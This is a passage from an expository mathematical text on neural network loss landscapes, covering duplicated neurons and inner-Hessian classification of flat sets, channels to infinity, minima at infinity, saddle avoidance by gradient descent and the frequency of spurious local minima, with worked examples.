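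- If all eigenvalues of $H^{\text{in}}$ are positive, the points with $0<\gamma<1$ are local minima and the others are saddles.
- If all are negative, the points with $\gamma<0$ or $\gamma>1$ are local minima and the others are saddles.
- If some are positive and some negative, every point on the line is a saddle.

Fukumizu and Amari also found such a minimum numerically. They fitted one sigmoid neuron to 100 noisy examples with one input and obtained an input weight of 0.475 and an output weight of 0.984. With one input and no bias (a constant added to a neuron's input), $H^{\text{in}}$ is a single number, here 1.910. They then split the neuron into two equal copies and tried a million random changes to the four weights, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, all of which raised the loss.

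### The classification for any number of copies

In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extended the criterion to any number of copies. They call $H^{\text{in}}$ the inner Hessian because the Hessian of the loss with respect to the neuron's input weights is the sum of a Gram matrix and $H^{\text{in}}$. The Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so $H^{\text{in}}$ can have negative eigenvalues even at a minimum.

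Their theorem applies to one-output networks with the squared loss and a twice continuously differentiable activation function. The narrow network must be at a local minimum with non-zero loss, but the Hessian there may have zero eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalues of the inner Hessian | All shares positive | One share positive, all others negative | Any other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| all positive | local minimum | saddle | saddle |
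| all negative | saddle | local minimum | saddle |
| some positive, some negative | saddle | saddle | saddle |

To see where the table comes from, move copy $j$ by $d_j$ and require $\sum_j\lambda_jd_j=0$, so that the first-order effects cancel. The loss then changes by

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j\,d_j^\top H^{\text{in}}d_j.$$

If the inner Hessian has only positive eigenvalues and all the shares are positive, every term is positive or zero. With the same Hessian, if only one share is positive and the others are negative, the condition on the $d_j$ makes the sum negative, so the loss can rise only if the inner Hessian has negative eigenvalues. For most other shares, the sum can take either sign. If a share is zero, saddles with the same loss lie arbitrarily close to the point, so the point itself is a saddle.

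This covers only moves whose first-order effects cancel. To prove that a point is a minimum, Ding and colleagues compare every nearby setting of the wide network with a setting of the narrow one. They add up the copies' output weights and take the average of their input weights, weighted by those output weights. When the table gives a local minimum, the wide network's loss is at least the narrow network's loss at this averaged setting, which is at least the loss at the narrow minimum.

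The last column of the table holds whenever the inner Hessian is nonzero, even if some of its eigenvalues are zero. Ding and colleagues describe these shares as a region of positive volume that is certain to consist of saddles. The region has positive volume only with three or more copies, where it includes shares such as $(1,1,-1)$. With two copies, it contains only the points $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$.

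If the inner Hessian is zero, the answer depends on the effect of small changes to the neuron's input weights. If arbitrarily small changes can make the slope of the loss with respect to its output weight non-zero, the flat set contains saddles, because we can give one copy a share of zero, change its input weights in this way and then lower the loss by moving its output weight. If small changes leave the neuron's output on every example exactly the same, the whole set consists of local minima. Ding and colleagues leave open the cases that meet neither condition.

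If the narrow network is at a saddle, every point in the flat set is a saddle. Any move in the narrow network can be reproduced in the wide one by changing each copy's input weights by the same amount as the original neuron's and dividing the change in output weight among the copies in proportion to their shares of that weight. The two networks still compute the same function, so any move that lowers the loss in the narrow network also lowers it in the wide one.

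### A worked case

Suppose a network with exponential activation $\sigma(z)=e^z$, one input and no bias is trained on three examples at $x=-1,0,1$ with targets $0,3,0$. A single neuron with $v=1$ and $w=0$ outputs 1 on all three, so the errors are $1,-2,1$ and the loss is 3. The Hessian in $v$ and $w$ has eigenvalues 3 and 4, so the point is a strict local minimum. The inner Hessian is the number $\sum_ke_kx_k^2=2$.

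If we split the neuron into two equal copies and move their input weights to $t$ and $-t$, the output becomes $\cosh(tx)$ and the loss becomes $2+\cosh^2t$. This loss rises from 3 as $t$ moves away from 0 in either direction. With output weights $2$ and $-1$ and input weights $t$ and $2t$, the loss is about $3-2t^2$ for small $t$, so it falls below 3. The minima therefore lie between $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$.

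Now change the targets to $1.5,0,1.5$. The same neuron is still at a strict local minimum, with errors $-0.5,1,-0.5$ and a loss of 0.75, but the inner Hessian is now $-1$. Moving two equal copies apart gives a loss of

$$\tfrac12+(\cosh t-1.5)^2,$$

which falls immediately and reaches $0.5$ at $t\approx0.96$. With output weights $2$ and $-1$, the same move as before raises the loss to about $0.75+t^2$. The minima are now outside the interval from 0 to 1.

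With three copies and output weights $1,1,-1$, the point is a saddle for both sets of targets. For the first set, setting the input weights to $t,t,2t$ lowers the loss by about $2t^2$. For the second, setting them to $t,-t,0$ lowers it by about $t^2$.

The ends of the interval are saddles, but they are hard to recognise from the Hessian alone. With the first targets and $\gamma=1$, the Hessian has two zero eigenvalues and no negative ones, yet the loss falls by about $t^3$ if we change the output weights to $1+t$ and $-t$ and the input weights to $t^2$ and $t+t^2$.

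### Several outputs

If the network has several outputs, each output's weight can be split differently among the copies of a neuron. Every split gives the same network function, but the point is certain to be stationary only if each copy's output weights are proportional to the original neuron's.

Minima are rarer with several outputs. Let $d_j$ be the sum over examples $k$ of $\sigma'(w\cdot x_k)\,x_k$ times the error of output $j$ on that example. For a copy with output weights $g_j$, the gradient with respect to its input weights is $\sum_jg_jd_j$, which is zero at the original split. Transferring a tiny amount of output weight from one copy to the other leaves the loss unchanged, but unless every $d_j$ is zero, we can choose the transfer so that this gradient becomes nonzero. Points with lower loss then exist arbitrarily close to the original point, so it is a saddle.

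One example is the two-output minimum discussed earlier, which duplication turned into a saddle. With one output and a non-zero output weight, $d$ is zero at every stationary point, so the argument does not apply.

Fukumizu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through the Hessian. In suitable coordinates, the Hessian has a diagonal block of zeros for the differences between the copies' output weights, and the $d_j$ appear in the off-diagonal block that links these differences to the input weights. A symmetric matrix with a zero diagonal block and a non-zero off-diagonal block in the same rows always has a negative eigenvalue.

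### ReLU neurons

The second derivative of the ReLU is zero away from its corner, so the inner Hessian cannot classify these points. Their type depends instead on the slopes of the loss at its kinks. When a ReLU neuron is duplicated, the slope of the loss as one copy turns is the original neuron's slope multiplied by that copy's share of the output weight. A negative share therefore makes an upward slope downward.

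Wu and colleagues used this to give exact conditions, while also allowing each copy's input weights to be rescaled by a positive factor, which does not affect the signs of the shares. The copies form a stationary point exactly when the original neuron has zero slope in every tangential direction or no share is negative. A type-1 local minimum (one without escape neurons) remains type-1 exactly when all these slopes are zero or every share is positive.

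When some slope is positive, a copy whose share is zero is an escape neuron with all its output weights equal to zero, so the point is a saddle. If a share is negative in this case, the point is not stationary. The line of stationary points therefore stops at a saddle, whereas for a smooth activation it continues forever in both directions. If instead all the slopes are zero, every way of dividing the output weight gives a local minimum.

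This does not contradict the theorem of Fukumizu and colleagues on saddles produced by duplicated ReLU neurons, because that theorem does not apply at type-1 minima.

All local minima of one-output networks are type-1, so the result of Wu and colleagues covers every duplicated minimum. It also suggests a way to continue training from a poor minimum, which is to duplicate a neuron that has a positive tangential slope and give one copy a zero or negative share. Training the wider network can then lower the loss.

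### How often training ends on such a set

*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* reports how often this happens with a smooth activation function. The researchers trained networks of one to five hidden neurons to fit a function of two inputs, starting from random weights of the usual size. The number of runs ranged from 100 for the smallest network to 1,600 for the largest. In networks without biases, 10% to 30% of the runs ended at a stable point with duplicated neurons. Networks of different sizes often reached exactly the same loss because they computed the same function.

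The researchers checked one of these solutions by moving the weights by $10^{-7}$ in the direction of lowest curvature from different points on the line, then continuing training. The weights returned to the line from points between $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$, but from points outside this interval they left the line and reached other minima.

When the researchers added biases, such endings almost disappeared. A bias acts as an extra input weight, so the inner Hessian gains a row and a column, and one more eigenvalue must have the same sign as the others. This may explain part of the drop. In a further 4,420 networks, all with biases and some with more than one hidden layer, they found almost no exact duplicates.

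These figures do not carry over to ReLU networks that start from tiny weights. In the fifty-neuron run, the neurons gathered in a few directions before they grew, even though the second input is always 1 and acts as a bias. Each grown group therefore consists of copies of one neuron, all with positive shares. The run ended on a flat set of this kind, and Wu and colleagues' result explains why dividing a neuron this way preserves the local minimum.

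### Testing along the flat set

A perturbation test covers only a small region around one point of the flat set. In Fukumizu and Amari's example, the nearest saddle on the line is about 0.70 away, where one copy's output weight reaches zero. Their random changes had a typical length of 0.002, so none came close to it. The test correctly identified the point as a local minimum, but it could not detect the path of constant loss from there to a point where the loss can decrease.

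A function of two variables from *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) makes this easy to see:

$$f(x,y)=x^2(1-y^2).$$

One plateau can contain both local minima and saddles. For example, $f(x,y)=x^2(1-y^2)$ is zero everywhere on the line $x=0$. Points on the line with $y$ between $-1$ and $1$ are local minima, the two points at $y=\pm1$ are saddles, and the points beyond them are local maxima. We can move from $(0,0.5)$ to $(0,1.1)$ without changing the value of $f$, and any small change in $x$ then lowers it by $0.21x^2$. In a network, the points beyond the boundary are saddles rather than maxima, because the loss also rises in some direction. "Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks" proves that some deep and very wide sigmoid networks have regions of local minima that can be escaped in this way.

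Training can escape such a plateau if it has some noise. Fukumizu and Amari trained three tanh neurons on one example at a time, starting near a duplicated minimum. Each example pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, so they can wander along the flat line until they reach the saddles. The error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped steeply. Without noise, the weights would settle on the part of the line made up of minima.

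To look for an exit directly, we can search a trained network for neurons whose input weights point in the same direction or, if the activation is smooth, are equal. We then merge them into one neuron, continue training the smaller network until it reaches a stationary point, and calculate the inner Hessian. Its eigenvalues and the copies' shares show whether the original point is a minimum and where the saddles begin. The descent is very weak just beyond the boundary, because the curvature is proportional to $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ and starts from zero, so we should go well past the boundary before moving the copies apart. Some descents that begin there run parallel to the line for a very long time.

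For ReLU neurons on a kink, the loss falls at first order beyond the boundary. Suppose twenty neurons share the first group's contribution equally at the end of the fifty-neuron run. Each then has an output weight of about 0.08, roughly 600 times the largest change in the perturbation test. Reducing one neuron's output weight to zero while the others compensate leaves the loss unchanged. If we continue until the weight is slightly negative, say $-h$, turning the neuron anticlockwise lowers the loss with a slope of about $0.17h$.

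## Can an apparent minimum be a descent that never ends?

Training that starts just beside the flat line of a duplicated neuron can enter an endless valley parallel to the line. Along the valley, the input weights of two neurons become more and more alike, while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative. The loss keeps falling, but ever more slowly. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues call these valleys channels to infinity in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*. In a network with four inputs and four hidden neurons, they moved the weights by $10^{-5}$ off the line at $\gamma=1.5$. Training entered a channel after a move in one direction and reached an ordinary minimum with finite weights after a move in the opposite direction.

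### How two neurons become a derivative

Any two neurons can be described by their average and their difference. Let $w$ be the average of their input weight vectors, $2\varepsilon$ the distance between these vectors, and $\Delta$ a vector of length 1 along the difference. Let $c$ be the sum of their output weights and $a/\varepsilon$ the difference. Together the neurons contribute

$$\frac c2\Big[\sigma\big((w+\varepsilon\Delta)\cdot x\big)+\sigma\big((w-\varepsilon\Delta)\cdot x\big)\Big]+a\,\frac{\sigma\big((w+\varepsilon\Delta)\cdot x\big)-\sigma\big((w-\varepsilon\Delta)\cdot x\big)}{2\varepsilon}$$

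to the output. The fraction is the usual finite-difference estimate of a derivative. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks while $w$, $\Delta$, $a$ and $c$ stay fixed, the contribution approaches

$$c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)+a\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate $\sigma'$. For the softplus activation $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of the ReLU, the gate is the sigmoid, which increases gradually from 0 to 1. The network can approach this function as closely as we like, but only if the output weights grow like $1/\varepsilon$.

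The errors of the estimate at first order in $\varepsilon$ cancel, so the loss near the end of the channel is

$$L\approx L_0+\kappa\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad \kappa=\sum_k e_k\Big[\tfrac c2(\Delta\cdot x_k)^2\sigma''(w\cdot x_k)+\tfrac a6(\Delta\cdot x_k)^3\sigma'''(w\cdot x_k)\Big],$$

where $L_0$ is the loss in the limit and $e_k$ are the errors there. If $\kappa$ is positive and the limit is a minimum in the other variables, the loss falls all the way to $\varepsilon=0$. If $\kappa$ is negative, some pair with finite weights has lower loss than the limit.

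Since the difference $D$ between the output weights is $a/\varepsilon$, the loss equals $L_0+\kappa a^2/D^2$. Its slope in $D$ is proportional to $1/D^3$, and therefore to $\varepsilon^3$. The channel also narrows, because changing a neuron's input weights changes the network's output in proportion to that neuron's output weight. The Hessian contains the square of this effect, so its largest eigenvalue grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

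### An example with four weights

A network with one input, no biases and two neurons with activation $\sigma(z)=e^z$ shows all of this. The inputs are $-2,-1,0,1,2$ and the targets are $-1.9,-1.2,0,1.2,1.9$. With input weights $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ and output weights $A$ and $-A$, the network outputs $2A\sinh(\varepsilon x)$.

For positive $x$ this curve bends upwards, but the targets bend downwards. The best fit is therefore the straight line $y=x$, with a loss of 0.05. The curve becomes a straight line only as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero and $A=1/(2\varepsilon)$ goes to infinity. In this example $\kappa=0.2$, so along the channel

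$$L\approx0.05+0.2\,\varepsilon^2=0.05+\frac{0.05}{A^2}.$$

With the targets $-2.1,-0.8,0,0.8,2.1$, which bend upwards, $\kappa$ would be $-0.2$. The network then fits all five examples exactly with $\varepsilon\approx0.77$ and $A\approx0.47$.

### Why training looks finished

Gradient descent doesn't get far along a channel, partly because the slope keeps falling. In the example, gradient flow makes $A$ grow like $(0.2t)^{1/4}$, where $t$ is the training time (the number of steps times the step size), so doubling the weights takes 16 times as long.

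The step size $\eta$ also limits how far gradient descent can follow a channel. Each step multiplies a displacement along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, gradient descent overshoots back and forth across the channel by more each time. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises along the channel until it reaches $2/\eta$, where the run stalls. The smallest separation the run can reach is proportional to $\sqrt\eta$, so a step size 100 times smaller gets the weights ten times further along the channel.

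The table shows both limits for the example. The last column assumes the largest stable step size for that row.

| Output weights | Loss above 0.05 | Largest eigenvalue | Largest stable step size | Steps to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm5$ | 0.002 | 500 | 0.004 | 780,000 |
| $\pm10$ | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 50 million |
| $\pm100$ | 0.000005 | 200,000 | 0.00001 | 50 trillion |

Someone watching this loss curve would stop the run long before the weights looked unusual. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, since adding $\tfrac12\cdot10^{-4}$ times the sum of the squared weights creates a minimum at $A\approx4.7$.

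### What the tests would show

The Hessian test wrongly suggests a minimum here. The function $0.05+0.05/A^2$ curves upwards, so the loss has positive curvature even along the channel. At $A=10$ all four eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, and the smallest is about $1.5\times10^{-5}$. In single precision, even the sign of that eigenvalue would be unreliable, because the rounding error is about $10^{-4}$ when the largest eigenvalue is 2,000. Martinelli and colleagues likewise found very small gradients and no negative eigenvalues at the end of their runs, including those that had entered channels.

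The perturbation test usually fails too. If we change each of the four weights at $A=10$ by a random amount of up to 0.001, most changes move the weights up the steep walls of the valley, and only about one in 30,000 lowers the loss. A test with 5,000 random changes would find only increases in loss about five times out of six.

Two other checks do reveal the channel. Safran and Shamir's condition for a nearby minimum compares the gradient with the smallest eigenvalue and the third derivatives. At $A=10$ the gradient has length $7\times10^{-5}$, and the condition would hold only if the third derivatives were below about $10^{-6}$, but some exceed 300. Newton's method also gives a clue, because at every point of the channel it predicts a minimum about a third further out. From $A=10$ it predicts one at 13.3, and from 13.3 it predicts one at 17.8.

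The simplest check is to keep training and record the size of the weights. They settle near a minimum with finite weights, but in a channel they keep growing in proportion to $t^{1/4}$, which gives a straight line of slope $\tfrac14$ on a log-log plot. If growth has stopped, we should compare the largest eigenvalue with $2/\eta$. If the two are equal, the step size may have stopped the growth, and a smaller one should let the weights grow and the loss fall again.

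### Finding channels in trained networks

Martinelli and colleagues counted a run as a channel if it met three criteria:

- the length of the vector of all weights exceeds 1,000;
- two neurons have nearly parallel input weights, with a cosine of the angle between them above 0.999;
- more than 90% of the change in the weights lies in the output weights of these neurons and in the directions of their input weights.

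The third criterion distinguishes a pair that is still moving along a channel from one that only has large, similar weights. The first criterion makes the count conservative because it excludes runs that stall early in a channel.

They applied these criteria to 4,420 networks, with 50 random starts for each combination of data set and architecture. One target was a smooth function with a curved valley, and the others were random functions with four degrees of roughness. The shallow networks had 2 to 16 inputs and 2 to 16 hidden neurons, and others had two or three hidden layers. Channels were common on every data set, and more common for rougher targets. Losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima.

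In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer, sometimes in several layers at once. Groups of three or more neurons can also form channels. Three neurons can approximate a second derivative of the activation function, which requires some output weights to grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The differential-equation solver never stopped inside a channel, but it also never brought $1/\varepsilon$ above a few hundred, so a minimum could still have existed at a smaller separation. To reach smaller separations, the researchers used a jump procedure. They calculated $w$, $\Delta$, $a$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$ for the pair, halved $\varepsilon$ while keeping the other four fixed, and converted the result back into ordinary weights. They then ran gradient flow briefly to return the network to the bottom of the valley, and repeated the process.

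In a test on a network with eight inputs, eight softplus neurons and 81 weights, the loss kept falling with $\varepsilon^2$, the largest eigenvalue grew like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and $a$, $c$ and the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$ settled at constant values. This is strong numerical evidence for a minimum at infinity. A proof would have to show that $\kappa$ is positive and that the limit is a minimum in all the other weights.

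### When the best solution lies at infinity

They could go much further with a network of four weights. It has no biases and two neurons with the S-shaped activation function $\sigma(z)=\operatorname{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, which rises from $-1$ to $1$. The target rises from $-2$ to $2$ in two steps, at $x=-0.5$ and $x=0.5$, and is nearly level in between. A single S-curve fits badly there because it is steepest in the middle. Subtracting a multiple of $x\,\sigma'(wx)$ flattens the middle and makes the fit much better.

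For normally distributed inputs, the loss can be calculated without a finite training set. In the limit $\varepsilon=0$, with the best values of $a$ and $c$, the loss has two local minima at positive $w$, and $\kappa$ is positive at both. Each is the end of a channel, and the better one has the lowest loss the network can approach. Gradient descent on small random batches and Adam both reached the entrance of a channel easily, but they were still stuck near it after about 50,000 passes through the data.

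In *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019), Lim, Michałek and Qi studied the general question of whether a network attains its lowest loss at finite weights. For some small data sets, it does not.

Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) proved in *SAD Neural Networks* that when the activation is smooth, such as the sigmoid, tanh or softplus, either gradient flow converges to a stationary point or the length of the weights grows to infinity. In the second case, the loss approaches a value that it also approaches along some sequence of ever larger weights for which the length of the weights times the length of the gradient tends to zero. Channels fit this description because the weights grow like $1/\varepsilon$ and the gradient shrinks like $\varepsilon^3$.

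They also found a large class of problems in which the second outcome is certain. Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree two or more, and the network and the training set are both large enough. Then the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. For the target $x^2$, two hidden neurons are enough if each neuron and the output have a bias:

$$\frac{\sigma(b+\varepsilon x)+\sigma(b-\varepsilon x)-2\sigma(b)}{\varepsilon^2\,\sigma''(b)}\;\to\;x^2\quad\text{as }\varepsilon\to0.$$

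The output of such a network grows at most linearly for large inputs, while $x^2$ grows faster, so the network cannot match the polynomial everywhere. These activation functions are so regular that a network that matched the polynomial on enough examples would have to match it everywhere, so an exact fit to those examples is impossible. Once gradient flow brings the loss below some positive threshold, the weights must therefore grow to infinity.

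Kranz and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomials, two differential equations and images of handwritten digits. The weights grew in every case as the loss fell. But weights could also grow during a finite run if they were approaching a distant minimum. The proof covers gradient flow but not gradient descent with finite steps.

### ReLU networks

The theorem of Kranz and colleagues does not cover the ReLU, and they note that for polynomial targets a ReLU network has a best solution at finite weights. For a finite training set we can also see directly why a pair of ReLU neurons need not go to infinity. If both neurons are active on an example, their finite difference is

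$$\frac{(w+\varepsilon\Delta)\cdot x-(w-\varepsilon\Delta)\cdot x}{2\varepsilon}=\Delta\cdot x,$$

which does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If both are inactive, it is zero. As soon as no example lies between the two kinks, the pair computes the gated linear unit exactly, and shrinking $\varepsilon$ further does not lower the loss.

With a continuous range of inputs, some always lie between the kinks of two ReLU neurons. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* gives an example with two inputs whose target is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and zero otherwise. This function jumps at $x_1=0$, so no finite ReLU network can match it exactly, but two neurons can approximate it arbitrarily well along a channel. According to the paper, gradient flow on finite data can get stuck at kinks instead.

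In the fifty-neuron run, the two grown groups have output weights of opposite signs, but their input weights point about 100 degrees apart, so they do not form such a pair.

### Proving that no minimum lies at infinity

The usual tools for studying a loss landscape examine stationary points, and a minimum at infinity has none. Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*, illustrate this with the function

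$$f(x)=\frac{x^2(1+x^2)}{1+x^4}.$$

The only stationary points of $f$ are the global minimum at zero and two maxima near $\pm1.55$. Yet gradient flow from $x=2$ moves outwards forever, and $f$ falls towards 1. For large $x$, $f$ is about $1+1/x^2$, which has the same shape as the loss along a channel.

The same can happen in more than one variable. In one of their examples, the task is to find four numbers $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for which the products $x_1y_1$, $x_2y_1$ and $x_2y_2$ all equal 1. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the products and 1. Every stationary point is either a perfect solution or a saddle with a direction of negative curvature, but gradient descent with step size 0.01 got stuck in three of ten runs from random starts. This happens, for example, when $x_1$ and $y_1$ are negative and $x_2$ and $y_2$ are positive. The first and last products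 can then reach 1, but the middle one is negative and can only approach zero from below, while $x_1$ and $y_2$ grow in magnitude. The loss approaches 1 instead of 0.

Josz and Li define a local minimum at infinity as an unbounded set of points, none of which has higher loss than the points just outside the set. The set is spurious if the loss everywhere in it exceeds the lowest possible value by at least some fixed amount. This definition also includes some flat regions that training never leaves, such as the dead region of a single ReLU neuron.

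Their theorem rules out spurious minima at infinity for a loss that has no ordinary spurious minima, provided that gradient flow from every starting point keeps the weights bounded. It also has some technical conditions, but most losses in machine learning meet them, so in practice we only need to prove that the weights stay bounded.

They proved this for networks of any depth without activation functions, which also have no ordinary spurious minima. They also proved it for a chain of single sigmoid neurons trained on one example. For a chain with one hidden neuron, the training equations imply that

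$$w_1x+e^{w_1x}-\tfrac12x^2w_2^2$$

stays constant, where $w_1$ is the input weight and $w_2$ the output weight. If $w_2$ stays bounded, so does $w_1$.

The result can fail with just two training examples. With inputs $1$ and $-1$ and targets $1$ and $-1$, the loss of one sigmoid neuron without a bias has a single stationary point, a saddle at the origin with loss 1. The loss approaches its infimum, $\tfrac12$, only as $w_1$ goes to plus or minus infinity, so every run whose loss falls below 1 continues forever. As in the XOR network, the neuron saturates and its slope approaches zero. For large positive $w_1$, the excess loss is about $e^{-w_1}$, so $w_1$ grows only like the logarithm of the training time. It reaches about 14 after a million units of time, which makes its growth much harder to notice than the growth in a channel.

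Josz and Li left open whether the weights stay bounded in sigmoid networks that are large enough to fit all their examples exactly.

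## How often does gradient descent end at a poor local minimum?

Some runs of gradient descent never settle, but many converge to finite weights. A standard argument implies that these runs should end at a local minimum, because gradient descent almost never converges to a saddle. How good that minimum is depends on the data, the width of the network and the size of the starting weights.

### Why a run that converges should reach a minimum

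Gradient descent moves away from a strict saddle, because each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement along a direction of negative curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, which exceeds 1. A run can converge to the saddle only if it starts on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, such as the line $y=0$ for $x^2-y^2$. This surface has zero volume, so random starting weights miss it.

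A run that starts elsewhere could still land on the surface later. Consider

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+g(y),\qquad g(y)=\begin{cases}-\tfrac12y^2&|y|\le1\\ \tfrac12y^2-1&|y|>1,\end{cases}$$

which has a strict saddle at the origin. With a step size of exactly 1, the first step from any point with $|y|>1$ lands on the origin, and the run stays there. With any other step size, no run that starts with $y\neq0$ ever reaches the origin.

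*Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) proves that a gradient descent step can squeeze a region of positive volume onto a surface only at exceptional step sizes. This can happen only if the determinant of $I-\eta H$ is zero throughout the region, where $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. For a ReLU network and a finite training set, this determinant is a polynomial in the weights and the step size on each smooth piece of the loss. It equals 1 at $\eta=0$, so it can be zero only on a set of zero volume. So for almost every step size and almost every starting point, gradient descent does not converge to a strict saddle at which the loss is smooth.

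Wu and colleagues showed that the loss of a one-output ReLU network falls at second order from every saddle, so every smooth saddle is strict. Together with the previous result, this means that if a run converges to a stationary point away from the kinks, that point is almost surely a local minimum.

Saddles on kinks are harder to analyze. When training starts from tiny weights, the saddles it approaches all lie on kinks, because a neuron with zero input weights receives exactly zero input from every example. Cheridito and colleagues extended their result to some non-smooth saddles, but only for networks with one input, a non-constant straight-line target, and a loss averaged over an interval. The theorem still omits saddles where a neuron's input weight and bias are both zero, and some saddles where no neuron is active inside the interval.

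The argument has three further gaps:

- **Finite training time.** The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many steps. A run can stay near a saddle for much longer than anyone trains.
- **Non-strict saddles.** These can attract many runs. On $x^3$ with step size 0.1, every start between 0 and $10/3$ converges to the saddle at zero. Networks with smooth activations have non-strict saddles too, for example at the ends of some of the flat lines that neuron duplication creates.
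- **Runs that do not converge.** The theorem does not apply to a run in a channel to infinity, or to one that keeps jumping across a valley because its step size is too large.

### Problems whose stationary points are all known

For a few small problems, researchers have found every stationary point, so we can see exactly which poor minima exist.

*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2021) describes the spurious local minima of ReLU networks with one input, a bias in every neuron and another bias in the output. The target is a straight line of slope $a\neq0$ on an interval of length $\ell$, and the loss is the integral of the squared error. At every spurious minimum, all neurons are inactive inside the interval, and the output is a constant equal to the target's average. A small change to the parameters either raises the loss or leaves the neurons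 inactive. If they stay inactive, only the output bias affects the loss, and it already has its best value. These minima exist at any width and all have the same loss, $a^2\ell^3/12$. Networks with the leaky ReLU, which has no inactive neurons, have no spurious minima.

For the target $y=x$ between 0 and 1, a neuron with normally distributed input weight and bias starts dead with probability $\tfrac38$. All ten neurons in a network would start dead in about one in 18,000 runs. Neurons can also die during training, so this is not the full probability of ending at a poor minimum.

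The saddles are more varied. At some of them the network's function zigzags around the target, with an even number $n$ of equally spaced corners, and the loss is

$$\frac{a^2\ell^3}{12\,(n+1)^4}.$$

Guarantees of success are rare, but Cheridito and colleagues proved one for networks with an even number $N$ of neurons. Almost every run that converges to a loss below $a^2\ell^3/\big(12(N-1)^4\big)$ converges to zero loss. With four neurons and the target $y=x$ between 0 and 1, this threshold is about 0.001. At the only saddles below it, all four neurons produce corners, so no neuron has zero weights and the avoidance theorem applies. The guarantee assumes that the run converges.

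*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) classifies the stationary points of the same problem for the activation $z^3$. The loss can come arbitrarily close to zero at any width, but an exact fit needs at least three neurons. With one or two neurons, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

Poor minima exist at every width here too, but they do not involve dead neurons. All neurons cross zero at the midpoint $m$ of the interval, and their sum is a multiple of $(x-m)^3$ plus a constant. For the target $y=x$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $\tfrac1{75}$. Each neuron's slope is the product of its input and output weights. The point is a local minimum if exactly one slope has the same sign as the target's and the rest have the opposite sign, and a saddle if two or more have the target's sign. Ding and colleagues found the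 same pattern for duplicated neurons when the inner Hessian has only negative eigenvalues. With ten neurons, only 10 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns give a minimum.

Li and colleagues give the most favourable classification, for two ReLU neurons that learn to imitate two others. It contains no spurious minima where both weight vectors are non-zero, which settles Tian's 2017 conjecture when the target vectors are at most 90 degrees apart. Every saddle has a direction of negative curvature, and gradient flow reaches a perfect solution from almost every starting point, whatever the size of the starting weights.

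They also estimated how long the run stays near the saddle halfway between the targets. For suitable small starting weights, the time before the neurons separate grows logarithmically with the number of inputs $d$, with a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ if the starting scale stays fixed. Their experiments with random starts matched this closely.

### Poor minima for almost every data set

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* that a shallow ReLU network has spurious minima on any finite training set whose inputs are all different and whose targets no linear function fits exactly. Real training sets usually meet the second condition. The proof covers networks with one output, at least two hidden neurons, and a bias in every neuron and in the output.

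The proof builds a minimum directly, which we can follow with the five examples of the fifty-neuron run:

1. Fit the best straight line to the targets, which is about $0.023-0.150x$.
2. Give the first neuron the input $1.023-0.150x$, which is positive on all five examples, and an output weight of 1.
3. Set the output bias to $-1$, so that the network's output is the line.
4. Give every other neuron a constant input of 1 and an output weight of 0.

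Every neuron is active on every example and stays active after any small enough change to the weights. The network's outputs on the examples therefore still form a straight line, and no straight line fits better than the current one, so the point is a local minimum, with a loss of 0.0697. The proof shows that this minimum is spurious by making some neurons active on only part of the data, which bends the function and lowers the loss.

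The same construction works for the leaky ReLU, even if its two slopes are almost equal. If the targets lie on a line, the constructed point fits them perfectly and is a global minimum, which is consistent with the classification for straight-line targets. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, Yun and colleagues constructed a small data set that the network can fit exactly but whose loss still has a spurious minimum.

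None of these ReLU minima is strict, because the weights can be rescaled without changing the loss. The paper cites a result by Venturi and colleagues that strict spurious minima cannot exist when the network has at least as many hidden neurons as examples.

The construction does not show how often training reaches such a point. A random neuron is active on all five examples with probability about 0.28, so all fifty neurons would start that way with probability about $10^{-28}$. Yet the fifty-neuron run ended with exactly the same outputs, the least-squares line, by a different path.

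### How often runs reach them

The best estimates of how often this happens come from Safran and Shamir, who verified that the points they counted lie close to true spurious minima. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of $n$ trained neurons and $k$ target neurons, with $n$ up to 20. The starting weight vectors had a length of about 1.

| Target neurons $k$ | Poor minima with $n=k$ | Poor minima with $n=k+1$ |
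|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18.0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
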